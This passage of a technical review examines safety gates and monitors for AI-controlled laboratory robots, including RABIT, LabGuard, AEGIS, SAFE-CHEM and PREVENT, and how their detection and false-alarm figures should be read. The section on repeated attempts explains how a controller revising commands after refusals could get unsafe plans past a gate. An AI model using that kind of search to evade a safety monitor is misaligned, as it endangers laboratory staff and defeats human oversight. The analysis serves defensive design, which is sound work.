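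*Safe-SDL* checks routine operations with simple models in under a second and dangerous operations with slower, more detailed models. Conditions in the laboratory may change while a slow simulation runs, so a gate should read the sensors again before sending the command.

Zhang and colleagues' temporal-logic gate, proposed in October 2026, checks commands before sending them and keeps monitoring while the equipment runs. The monitor works independently of the learned controller and stays active when the controller sends nothing, such as during an hour of cooling. If a safety reading is invalid or out of date, the margin is too small, or a device's heartbeat (a regular signal that it is still connected) stops, the gate blocks pending commands and starts a prepared response. It also blocks a command if it cannot log the proposal and its own decision.

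The team has not yet validated this gate on hardware. It plans to count violations, intercepted hazards and false alarms, and to measure how long the system takes to reach a safe state after a fault. Counting false alarms is important because a gate that blocked every command would have no violations but would be useless.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real equipment. It describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a live digital record of a liquid-handling workstation. Before the equipment runs a block of commands, VERID tries the block on a copy of this record. In one experiment, an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette channels into a trough together. The eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent then planned to mix with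 seven channels, which span 63.0 mm, and to take samples with four channels at a time. VERID caught a real error in this case, but measuring its detection rate would require experiments with many known faults.

### Delays, gaps and wrong records

A gate always acts on old measurements. Suppose the thermometer in the example reactor lags by 30 seconds while the vessel warms at 2 K/min. The dosing filter then starts slowing the pump at a true temperature of 77 °C instead of 76 °C, and the vessel still stays below 80 °C. With a lag of two minutes, the filter doesn't start slowing the pump until the vessel reaches 80 °C, and the temperature peaks at 82 °C.

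$\gamma$ affects how much delay the filter can tolerate. With $\gamma = 2$ per minute, the controller can dose at full speed until the reading reaches 79 °C, which is better for production, but a 30-second lag is enough to take the vessel to 80.5 °C.

Infrequent checks have a similar effect. If the original filter recalculated its limit only every five minutes, a reading of 76 °C would let the pump run at full speed until the vessel reached 86 °C. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so it could clip a flask between two readings that both show a safe distance. Zhang and colleagues say that engineers must assess, on the actual hardware, delays, measurement errors and violations between samples.

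Faster checks do not help if the record is wrong. In one of Delley and colleagues' experiments, mixing left a film of dye inside seven pipette tips. The film later washed into the wells and added 4.9 µL, about 41% more than intended. VERID's simulation did not model the film, so VERID did not reject anything, and only measurements after the run revealed the error.

In another experiment, the tips dispensed and mixed at the very bottom of the wells, which left much of the dye there. Each step should have halved the concentration, but for three of the four dyes the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. If that error repeated over all eleven steps, the final liquid would be roughly 24 to 51 times as concentrated as intended. The experiments used only food dyes and water, so these mistakes were harmless. With a toxic or reactive chemical, a gate could approve a dangerous next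 step because the recorded concentration was far too low.

*Safe-SDL* describes a related failure in a chemical synthesis. The reaction produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product, so mass spectrometry could not distinguish them, and the software continued as if the synthesis had succeeded. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which distinguishes molecules by their structure. Duplicating a sensor, such as adding a second thermometer of the same type in the same place, would be less useful because one cause could make both readings wrong.

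Even with perfect information, a gate enforces only the rules that people have written. A limit on the pump does not stop the robot arm from pouring a beaker of the same reagent into the vessel, so the rule has to cover every route by which reagent can enter.

### Repeated attempts

After a refusal, an AI agent usually tries something else. This is useful when the new plan is safer, as with the seven pipette channels, but it also gives unsafe plans more chances to get past the gate. If each distinct unsafe attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

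Real attempts may not be independent. A deterministic gate always gives the same result for the same command in the same state, so repetition alone does not help the controller. Ten variants of one command may also all fail for the same reason. But a controller that uses the gate's explanations to revise its commands could succeed more often on later attempts. If its developers also train it on those results, they are in effect running a falsification search against the gate.

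Limiting the number of attempts to three instead of ten reduces the chance of a miss from 40% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues include a limit on retries and a deadline, after which the run ends. A laboratory could also require a person to review the plan after a second refusal, since repeated refusals suggest a problem with the plan.

### When stopping is unsafe

Blocking a command leaves the equipment in its current state, which may be dangerous, so the gate needs a fallback action for each situation. Cutting all power to the example reactor stops the pump but also the cooling, so unreacted reagent can still overheat the vessel. A robot arm that freezes while holding an open vial of volatile liquid lets vapour escape into the room.

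| Situation | Unsafe response | Better fallback action |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent is still reacting | Cut all power | Stop the pump, but keep the stirrer running and apply full cooling |
| Reagent has built up while the stirrer was off | Restart the stirrer immediately | Stop the pump, apply full cooling, and restart the stirrer only when $T_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is at most 80 °C |
| The arm holds an open vial of volatile liquid | Freeze the arm | Put the vial in a ventilated holder, then stop |
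| The arm is inside an instrument | Close the door | Keep the door open and withdraw along the path of entry |

A fallback action can have its own requirements. The arm can put down a vial only if the holder has a free place, so the gate should reserve one before the arm picks up the vial. The arm also needs a clear path. If a person has stepped into it, the best remaining option may be to stay still and sound an alarm.

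Cooling can slow a reaction and leave much of the reagent unreacted, which is safe only while the vessel stays cool. The gate should keep the batch marked as hazardous until measurements show that the reagent is gone, because the reaction could speed up again if someone warmed the vessel.

Some laboratory operations, such as mixing two chemicals, cannot be undone, so software cannot "roll back" these operations when they fail, as designers sometimes plan to do. Zhang and colleagues' design marks them as irreversible so that the software can require higher approval or forbid automatic retries.

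### Why interlocks stay independent

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems that must work when other equipment fails. Engineers in this field usually keep an interlock separate from the controller so that one fault does not disable both. For the example reactor, the interlock could be a temperature switch with its own sensor that cuts power to the pump at 78 °C but leaves the stirrer and cooling running.

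The chance that the gate and the interlock both fail depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose the gate misses 5% of dangerous commands and the interlock fails in one case out of 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one case out of 20,000. If they share a thermometer, and bad readings that defeat both cause 1% of the gate's misses, both fail in about one case out of 1,800, even though the interlock itself is no less reliable.

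A separate interlock is also easier to trust over time, because retraining the controller or updating the gate does not change it, and it still works if the computer running them crashes. Zhang and colleagues keep device interlocks active regardless of the learned model's confidence. They also plan to leave physical interlocks on when they disable the gate for comparison tests on hardware.

Because the interlock is simple, it covers fewer hazards. A temperature switch cannot measure how much reagent remains unreacted. If cooling has failed and the vessel contains 0.10 mol of unreacted reagent when the switch acts at 78 °C, the temperature can still reach 83 °C.

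The laboratory can close this gap by limiting the amount of reagent available to the pump. If the supply bottle contains only 0.20 mol, the reagent can heat the vessel by at most 10 K. A batch that starts at 70 °C or below then cannot exceed 80 °C, even if the cooling, the gate and the interlock all fail. No software error can override this limit, although a person could by refilling the bottle.

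*Safe-SDL* recommends similar measures for high-energy materials work, including limits on the total energy available and enough thermal mass to survive a complete cooling failure. For pressure vessels, it relies on rupture discs and relief valves, which open without any signal from the control system. Some processes leave little alternative to such measures because they happen far too fast for a person to intervene. Flash Joule heating, for example, can exceed 3,000 K within milliseconds.

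### European rules on learned safety components

European law treats a learned component differently if its purpose is to protect people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive. According to guidance from the German accident insurers, DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers must follow the directive through 19 January 2027 and the regulation from 20 January, with no transition period.

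The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the new law, lists six categories that require third-party assessment. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A gate that kept learning while it protected workers would fit this description, and a hard-wired temperature switch clearly would not. The wording is less clear about a neural network with fixed weights.

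In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. The Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | Change |
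|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can use AI Act standards to show that they meet the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French occupational risk body, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly performs functions once left to mechanical safeguards or human judgement.

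The Omnibus also redefines "safety component" in the AI Act, and this affects which machinery systems the new requirements will cover. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the law's introduction, AI used only for automation or performance optimisation does not perform a safety function. A controller that optimises dosing therefore does not qualify by its purpose, but it might qualify if its failure could overheat a reactor. An independent interlock would strengthen the argument that such a failure does not endanger anyone.

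Many self-driving laboratories may fall outside these rules. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. A rig that researchers build for one project could qualify, while a commercial robot arm on the same bench probably would not.

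## Experiments on monitors for laboratory robots

Several research groups have tested monitors on laboratory robots or in simulated laboratories. Some monitors check commands, and others use cameras or gas sensors to observe the robot. In most tests on real equipment, people wrote the faulty commands or staged the hazards, while most tests with learned controllers took place in simulation. The results therefore do not apply directly to an opaque controller in a working laboratory.

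### RABIT's rules and checks

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia runs chemistry experiments with a robot arm, a solid-dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Researchers control them with short Python scripts. The dosing device's glass door has broken more than once because a script left out the command to open it. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor meant to stop such mistakes.

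To find rules, the team searched three months of recorded commands for regular patterns, asked the laboratory's researchers about their safety concerns, and collected the checks that researchers had already written into their scripts. If a pattern conflicted with what the researchers said, the team followed the researchers. This produced eleven general rules that should suit most laboratories.

| Subject | General rules |
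|---|---|
| Doors | The arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed. A door cannot close while the arm is inside. A device starts only with its door closed. The door stays closed while the device runs. |
| Arm movements | The arm moves only to unoccupied places. It picks something up only if it is holding nothing. |
| Containers | Devices that heat, stir or shake run only with a container inside, and only if it is not empty. A transfer needs both stoppers off. It also needs a filled source and a receiving container that is not full. |
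| Settings | Values such as temperature and stirring speed stay below a fixed threshold. |

Four more rules apply only to the Hein Lab. Liquid may go only into a container that already holds solid. A container may go into the centrifuge only if it holds both a solid and a liquid, it has a stopper, and a red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

Rule 4 of the example reactor is the same as RABIT's first door rule. Rule 2, which allows dosing only while the stirrer runs, could be a local rule. The 80 °C limit (illustrative, like all the reactor's figures) is harder to include because RABIT's threshold rule limits the temperature a script may request from a heater, and a reaction can overheat a vessel without any such request.

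RABIT applies the rules in five steps:

1. At the start, it asks every device for its current state.
2. It intercepts the next command and checks the preconditions. If one fails, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
3. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, it checks the whole path for collisions. Without a simulator, it checks only whether the destination is free.
4. It works out what state the equipment should reach, sends the command, and asks the devices for their actual state.
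5. If the two states differ, it reports a malfunction and stops.

The Hein Lab recommended stopping the experiment immediately, although Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that this can be dangerous if the arm is holding a volatile substance.

A fault in RABIT could lead to an accident, so the team tested it in three stages. The first was a simulator that represents each device as a box and checks whether the arm's path passes through any of them. The second was a testbed with two inexpensive robot arms and devices made of cardboard or toys, where real collisions do little damage. The third was the working laboratory.

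### Sixteen planted mistakes

The team first deliberately broke each rule, in the simulator or on the testbed, and RABIT detected every violation. This showed that the rules worked as written, but not how many realistic mistakes they covered. To find out, the team asked a collaborator to act as a naive programmer and put mistakes into working testbed scripts. The collaborator could change coordinates and delete or reorder commands, and made 16 potentially unsafe changes.

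RABIT caught eight of the 16. It caught 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the simulator running as well. It never raised a false alarm.

Some of the original misses were collisions between the two arms. In one case, the script sent an arm to a spot near the vial rack that the other arm already occupied. The arms use separate coordinate systems, and converting them to a shared one left an average error of 3 cm. The team instead allowed only one arm to move at a time, or put a software "wall" between them.

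RABIT also used the dimensions of an empty gripper when the arm was holding a vial. One change lowered a pickup height from 0.10 to 0.08, which drove the vial into the platform and broke it. The team corrected this by including the held object in the arm's dimensions.

Another miss came from an arm that silently ignored a command to move to an impossible position. If the skipped position was part of a detour around an obstacle, the arm goes straight to the next position and hits the obstacle. RABIT's comparison of expected and actual states did not reveal the skipped movement, but the simulator predicted the collision.

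The modifications did not help when a script left out the command to pick up a vial. The arm carried out the rest of the experiment with an empty gripper, and RABIT had no pressure sensor or camera to detect the missing vial.

If the 16 changes were a random sample of mistakes, catching 13 would put the true detection rate between about 54% and 96%, with 95% confidence. This range is probably too high, because the team modified RABIT after seeing which of these mistakes it had missed. The original result of eight out of 16, with a range of about 25% to 75%, is a better guide to how well RABIT would detect new mistakes without its simulator. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behaviour in practice.

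Without the simulator, RABIT caught 12 mistakes, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. The team ranked wasted chemicals, such as spilled solid, as the least severe outcome. A laboratory that handles toxic powders would rank a spill much higher, so RABIT's results would look worse there.

Checking a command took about 0.03 seconds without the simulator, which made the experiment 1.5% slower. With the simulator it took about 2 seconds, which more than doubled the running time. Most of that delay came from the simulator's graphical interface, which the team planned to bypass.

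In the working laboratory trial, one researcher with 30 minutes of training spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT. The team then spent about four hours correcting the description. One error was a location entered with a minus sign instead of a plus sign, which can make the monitor protect an empty part of the bench and leave the real device unprotected. After the corrections, RABIT caught every unsafe scenario the researcher tried, but the researcher said setting it up without help would have been impossible.

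### Applying RABIT's results to learned controllers

If a language model writes a script that sends the arm into a closed device, RABIT will block the command as it would a student's. This part of the result applies to any controller that uses the same named commands.

The detection rate does not apply to scripts written by a language model, because it depends on the mix of mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches every door error and no missing-vial errors. If door errors make up 80% of a programmer's mistakes but only 20% of a language model's, and missing-vial errors make up the rest, the monitor catches 80% of the programmer's mistakes and 20% of the model's. The collaborator also changed one or two lines of working scripts, whereas a language model may write a whole protocol around a wrong assumption.

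Robot policies that output joint positions are harder to monitor this way, because software cannot look up a list of joint angles in a table of preconditions. A policy that sends 50 commands a second also leaves the monitor only 0.02 seconds to check each one, which is less than RABIT's faster check takes.

### LabGuard's translation of written rules

RABIT's users have to enter rules by hand. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to produce monitors from laboratories' existing written safety rules. They collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from standard hazard statements in the PubChem chemical database, 50 written by experts for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrasing expanded these to 812 examples. Five annotators reviewed every rule and paraphrase, and a majority decided the correct translation.

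Each translation fills in six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach, they are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite |
| Commands covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
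| Response | Block |

A fine-tuned language model with eight billion weights fills in the fields, and conventional software helps to identify the substances. A compiler then turns the fields into an executable monitor. During the run, the monitor compares each proposed action with a record of every container's contents, including their volume and temperature, and can pass, change or block the action. The language model is not used during the run, so its speed and randomness do not affect individual decisions.

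The compiler rejects translations that do not fit one of its 15 rule types. This is better than running a meaningless check, but it leaves the original hazard unmonitored. A laboratory using such a system would need someone to review the rejected rules.

Yang and colleagues tested the translator on rules from sources they had excluded from its training. It identified the commands to which a rule applies with an F1 score of 79.4%. F1 combines the share of correct items that a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The translator reproduced the rule's exact condition in only 23.1% of cases. Some of the apparent errors may be harmless, since the team notes that its scoring can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different.

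### LabGuard's results on unsafe cases

The team replayed 100 scripted cases through the monitors to see how translation errors affect safety. Seventy cases were unsafe, covering seven kinds of hazard, and 30 were safe.

| Source of the monitor's rules | Unsafe cases caught, out of 70 | False alarms, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 | 7 |
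| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

The first row is odd because a system without a monitor should catch nothing. The scoring seems to give credit for some cases that end safely for other reasons.

Even with correct translations, the monitors missed 16 unsafe cases because the rule format could not express them. The language model's translation errors caused another 13 misses. A perfect translator would therefore raise the detection rate from 59% to 77%, and detecting the rest would require new types of rule.

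The example reactor needs a monitor to track reactions that give off heat, which is one type of tracking LabGuard lacks. LabGuard can express a temperature limit such as 80 °C, but it would have to be extended to express the limit on the cooling-failure temperature, $T + 50n \le 80$.

LabGuard's best-known result compares ways of translating safety rules into monitors. Unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes when an untuned language model translated the rules, 34.2% with simple text patterns, and 23.8% with the full LabGuard system. The paper's abstract says the system reduces unsafe events "from 39.5% to 23.8% after monitor compilation", which sounds like a comparison of robots with and without monitors, but both figures come from runs with monitors. The comparison has no result without a monitor, so it does not show how many unsafe events the monitors prevented.

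### LabGuard with a learned controller

Yang and colleagues also attached LabGuard to ACT, the imitation-learning policy that did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' chemistry tests. They tested the combination on 14 tasks in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. The monitor changed or blocked at most 0.42% of the policy's steps, and the success rate rose on every task. For heating a liquid, it rose from 33.3% to 46.7%.

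These runs show that the monitor did not hinder the controller, but they provide little evidence about safety. The team counted violations using the monitor's own log, which recorded between 0.2 and 0.6 per episode. That log omits any accident the monitor failed to recognise. Nothing logged violations when the policy ran alone, so the team has no count for that case. The gains in success are also uncertain, because results for the liquid-heating task varied by about ten percentage points between random seeds. The paper gives the number of episodes per seed as 10 in some places and 30 in others.

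A separate pouring test used a weak policy and conditions chosen to provoke unsafe behaviour. LabGuard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and collisions from 1.9 to 0.5, and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. In this test, the team scored recordings of all the runs afterwards, including those without a monitor, so the comparison is fair.

The main text describes the scoring as a check independent of the running monitor, but the appendix says the team replayed the recordings through the same compiled rules. If the appendix is right, both the monitor and the scoring would miss a hazard that the rules don't cover.

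Much of the improvement may also have come from LabGuard's filter, which keeps the arm within fixed limits on position, joint angle and speed, rather than from translating written rules. On its own, the filter reduced violations to 0.9 per episode and raised success to 30%. A laboratory could install such limits without a language model.

### AEGIS before and during a run

The Opentrons OT-2 is a low-cost robot that transfers liquids between wells, the small compartments of a laboratory plate. Unlike more expensive machines, it has no pressure sensors to detect a failed transfer. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that checks the Python protocol before the run and a camera that monitors the pipette during it. The system is mainly meant to prevent ruined experiments, but the errors it is designed to catch could also put the wrong amount of a hazardous chemical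 in a vessel.

The protocol check gives the language model 22 written rules for five families of laboratory procedure. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a sample containing DNA and a control that must contain none. A program that breaks this rule is still valid and runs smoothly, but it contaminates the control.

The team tested the check on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error. Five language models each caught all 13. They also flagged two tutorial protocols that the team had considered correct, and both turned out to reuse a tip wrongly. The models wrongly flagged between one and three of the nine correct protocols.

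The written rules mainly reduced false alarms. Without them, the models flagged three to eight of the nine correct protocols. Software that searched for fixed patterns in the code, without a language model, missed five errors. Detecting four of these required following the program's logic, such as noticing that a loop reuses a tip by default.

Each of the 13 planted errors broke one of the 22 rules given to the language model, so they were not a random sample of possible errors. If they had been, catching all 13 would put the detection rate above about 75%, with 95% confidence. Setty and colleagues describe the test as a measure of rule coverage and do not claim that it shows detection of unfamiliar errors. If a laboratory uses the same language model to write and check protocols, the model may also miss errors caused by its own misunderstandings, and errors planted by people do not test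 for this.

The camera check takes four images of the pipette tip, from drawing up liquid to leaving the well. A statistical model then reconstructs the images, and a large reconstruction error suggests that something went wrong. The model is fitted only to normal transfers, so it needs no examples of failures.

In recorded tests on plates that the model had not seen, this check caught 23 of 36 planted failures and wrongly flagged 6 of 10 normal wells.

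| Planted failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Only 25% of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| Only 50% dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| Only 75% dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispensing | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |

The check therefore flagged 64% of failed wells and 60% of normal ones, so an alarm at that threshold was almost uninformative. The paper's headline F1 score is nevertheless 0.71, because more than three-quarters of the test wells had failed. However, the test included very few normal wells, and the check separates failed wells from normal ones better at other thresholds.

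In live use, the statistical model sends suspicious wells to a language model that accepts images, and the language model decides whether to pause the robot. The team ran each live test five times.

| Planted failure | Caught by the default system | Caught when the language model checked every well |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispensing, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
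| Partial dispensing, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Water is nearly invisible in a transparent tip, and many laboratory chemicals are just as clear. Checking every well with the language model also made one result worse. After dispensing, a tip that never contained liquid looks the same as one that emptied normally, and the language model tended to classify the transfer as successful.

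When AEGIS triggered a pause, the robot stopped an average of 13.3 seconds after the failed transfer. Collecting the images and waiting for the language model took about 9.5 seconds, and the robot then continued to the next point where it could pause. In the example reactor, 13.3 seconds of full dosing adds 0.022 mol, enough to raise the temperature by 1.1 K. A monitor this slow could not enforce rule 3, which requires dosing to stop within 10 seconds.

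### SAFE-CHEM and disagreement between networks

A monitor can also respond to signs that the learned controller is in an unfamiliar situation. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) trained up to 15 neural networks to do the same task, each with different random initial weights and a different quarter of the demonstrations. The robot follows the average of their commands. If the networks disagree strongly, the situation probably differs from those in training, so a rule-based backup controller takes over. This is a version of the Simplex design in which disagreement, rather than a physical limit, triggers the switch.

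The team based the trigger on the disagreement in successful runs. In the strictest version, disagreement counts as high if it exceeds 90% of the values from those runs. The backup takes over when disagreement has been high in about eight of the last ten steps for more than two of the robot's seven command components. At 50 steps a second, this takes about 0.2 seconds, much less than AEGIS needs to interpret its images.

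Jones and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.91 for detecting runs that would fail, but no separate detection and false-alarm rates at those settings. Monitors with the same F1 score can have very different consequences for safety. If half of the test runs were failures, a monitor scoring 0.90 could catch 82% of them with no false alarms, or catch all of them but raise false alarms in 22% of successful runs.

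The team then tested the system on three simulated tasks, with 300 episodes for each setting. Switching raised the success rate of a five-network controller from 63.7% to 98.3% when picking up an object and placing it on an instrument. It raised the success rate of a 15-network controller from 42% to 68% when inserting a vial into a rack.

Safety improved less consistently. The team counted a safety violation when the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In the lifting task, ten networks without the backup caused no violations. With the backup and the most relaxed trigger, violations occurred in 0.7% of episodes, or about two in 300. The backup sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. In the insertion task, a single network caused violations in 62.3% of episodes. Using several networks lowered this rate considerably, but adding the backup did not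 lower it further.

Disagreement also fails as a warning when all the networks make the same mistake. In some insertion runs, a vial sat badly in the rack, but the networks didn't disagree enough to trigger the backup. A laboratory could reduce this problem by also checking the vial's position directly.

The approach depends on being able to train the policies. A laboratory that trains its own can make 15, but one that buys a sealed controller has only one command to examine. The second laboratory could ask a commercial language model the same question 15 times, but the answers would come from the same weights and could share the same error.

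Jones and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place policy on a real robot arm without retraining it. They present this as a demonstration and report no success or violation rates for it, so their numerical evidence comes from simulation.

### PREVENT's cameras and gas sensors

PREVENT is mainly meant to detect the dropped vials and puddles that a mobile robot's laser scanner misses. Veeramani and colleagues equipped a mobile robot with two cameras and two gas sensors. The robot continuously checks the floor ahead while it drives, and it stops to inspect the target before its arm picks something up or puts something down.

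The system uses one neural network to detect unusual images and a second to classify them. The gas sensor measures solvent vapour. If the combined evidence suggests a real hazard, the robot waits and sends a picture to a chemist, who decides whether it may continue.

Each sensor made mistakes when used alone. The first network was right in 92% to 97% of trials, depending on the task. The second was right in only 40% to 63% of trials before the team trained it on images from the laboratory, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The gas sensor was right in 88% to 90% of trials, and its readings from exposed isopropanol, a common solvent, often stayed below the alarm threshold.

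The team used 54 runs to find a good combination of checks. Single sensors mostly failed by missing hazards, while pairs of sensors tended to stop the robot when it was safe to continue. The team then tested the chosen combination in 60 more runs, half of them with staged hazards. It caught every hazard and raised no false alarms. Without these checks, the robot failed in every run with a hazard, through collisions or unsafe handling.

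With 30 of 30 hazards detected, the miss rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, and the same bound applies to the false-alarm rate. The staged hazards were also similar to those in the 5,003 images used to train and check the networks, and the robot met them at the same three places. Veeramani and colleagues say the networks need further training before being used for other tasks. Adding a new instrument to a self-driving laboratory would therefore require new images and tests.

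In runs without a hazard, the inspections added about 8% to the time for driving between stations, 15% to the time for picking up a rack and 57% to the time for putting one down.

### *Chemist Eye* and the people in the room

*Chemist Eye* describes fixed cameras in a Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. Ordinary cameras that also measure distance monitor for people who are not wearing a lab coat or may have collapsed. Infrared cameras monitor places where a fire could start, such as a hotplate. A general-purpose model that accepts images and text answers questions such as whether a person is wearing a lab coat.

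When the system detects a problem, it can play a spoken warning or message the laboratory's staff. It can also show the model a map of the room, ask it where the robots should go, and send them there. It does this to keep the robots' lithium batteries away from the heat of a suspected fire, or to leave a clear path for help if someone is injured.

The team tested the system by replaying recordings from the laboratory, including 2,000 images of a worker with and without a lab coat. Overall, it scored 97% for spotting hazards and 95% for choosing what the robots should do. Such accuracy figures combine misses with false alarms, and their meaning depends on how often hazards occur. If a camera checked one image a second and wrongly flagged 3% of safe images, it would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm could reduce that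 number but would slow the response.

The infrared threshold needs similar care because the 55 °C used in the tests would trigger an alarm during every normal batch in the example reactor, which runs at 70 °C. Raising the threshold to 85 °C would stop those alarms, but the alarm would then go off only after the contents had passed the 80 °C limit.

*Chemist Eye* also shows how a monitor can become another opaque controller. At 95% accuracy, its model would make a bad decision about once in 20, and a badly chosen position could put a robot in front of an exit. A conventional program could check each proposed position against a list of exits and fire locations before the robot moves.

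### How false alarms affect a monitor's use

Wattoo and colleagues visited a second laboratory at their university, the Berlinguette Lab, whose staff had stopped using safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. Even a monitor with a high detection rate in tests cannot prevent accidents if staff stop using it.

False alarms become a bigger problem when real failures are rare, as they should be in a working laboratory. Suppose ten transfers in 1,000 fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of normal transfers. It would raise nine correct alarms and 99 false ones. At the rates from AEGIS's recorded camera test, it would raise about six correct alarms and 594 false ones, so AEGIS needs its second check by a language model.

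RABIT's lack of false alarms is therefore encouraging, but the paper does not report how many safe commands RABIT checked. PREVENT's 30 safe runs are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. At that rate, a robot that carries out 100 tasks a day could stop unnecessarily ten times a day and have to wait for a chemist each time. Running a monitor for a few weeks without letting it stop anything would give a laboratory a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate than any of these tests.

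### What command checks and cameras miss

Command checks use the instructions and the recorded state of the equipment, while cameras and gas sensors monitor what is physically happening, as far as they can detect it. The two kinds of monitor therefore tend to miss different problems.

| Event | Command check | Camera or gas sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is about to enter a closed device | Blocks the command if the door sensor is right | May react too late |
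| A script reuses a contaminated tip | Can find the error before the run | Shows a normal transfer |
| The arm continues without a vial | Misses it without a gripper sensor | Can show the empty gripper |
| The robot dispenses too little clear liquid | Records the full amount | Often misses it |
| Solvent spills on the floor | Has no record of it | Usually detects it |
| Acid is about to meet bleach | Blocks the command if the records are right | Shows two clear liquids |
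| A bottle has the wrong label | Trusts the label | Shows a normal bottle |

Using both kinds of monitor should catch more problems than using either alone, but the published detection rates do not show how many more. RABIT caught 13 of 16 failures and AEGIS caught 23 of 36, but the failures were different, so multiplying the two miss rates would not estimate the share of failures that both miss. AEGIS includes both kinds of check, but Setty and colleagues tested each kind on a separate set of failures. A better test would run both monitors on the same planted faults and count the faults that both miss.

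Some hazards would escape both monitors even if each worked perfectly. In the earlier example, the reactor is at 70 °C and contains 0.3 mol of unreacted reagent. The command record shows that the stirrer was running and every dose was within its limit. If the reagent is colourless, the camera shows a clear liquid at a normal temperature. The command record and the camera image would look the same if the reagent had already reacted. Only a measurement of the heat released or the chemicals present can tell the two cases apart.

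## Benchmarks and operating records from automated laboratories

The monitor tests mostly used planted or staged faults, but benchmarks and operating records can provide evidence about the controllers themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing controllers. An operating record is the log of what a controller and its equipment did in ordinary use.

### Knowledge, plans and behaviour

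A laboratory safety benchmark may test whether a model can answer questions about hazards, write a safe plan, or act safely while the equipment runs. For the example reactor, a knowledge question might be why dosing into an unstirred vessel is dangerous. A planning test might check that the model's protocol starts the stirrer before the pump. A behaviour test might stall the stirrer halfway through a batch. A model could pass the first two tests yet keep dosing after the stall because it never checks the stirrer again.

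*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the safety knowledge of 19 language models, some of which also accept images. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, the model has to list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular unsafe actions.

| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
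| Multiple choice with an image | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Predicting the result of an unsafe action | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Listing the hazards in a scenario | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

The hazard-listing score partly measures how many hazards a model lists. GPT-4o-mini scored highest because its longer lists matched more of the reference answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked every model for exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o-mini. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o warned repeatedly about fire but missed burns and harmful vapour, so it covered only one of the three reference hazards.

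The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, the category closest to a controller's work. Giving models extra reference text often made their answers worse, perhaps because general safety information distracted them from the details of the scenario. In the AEGIS tests, by contrast, written rules chosen for the procedure reduced false alarms. Giving a model a short list of relevant rules may therefore work better than giving it the laboratory's whole safety manual.

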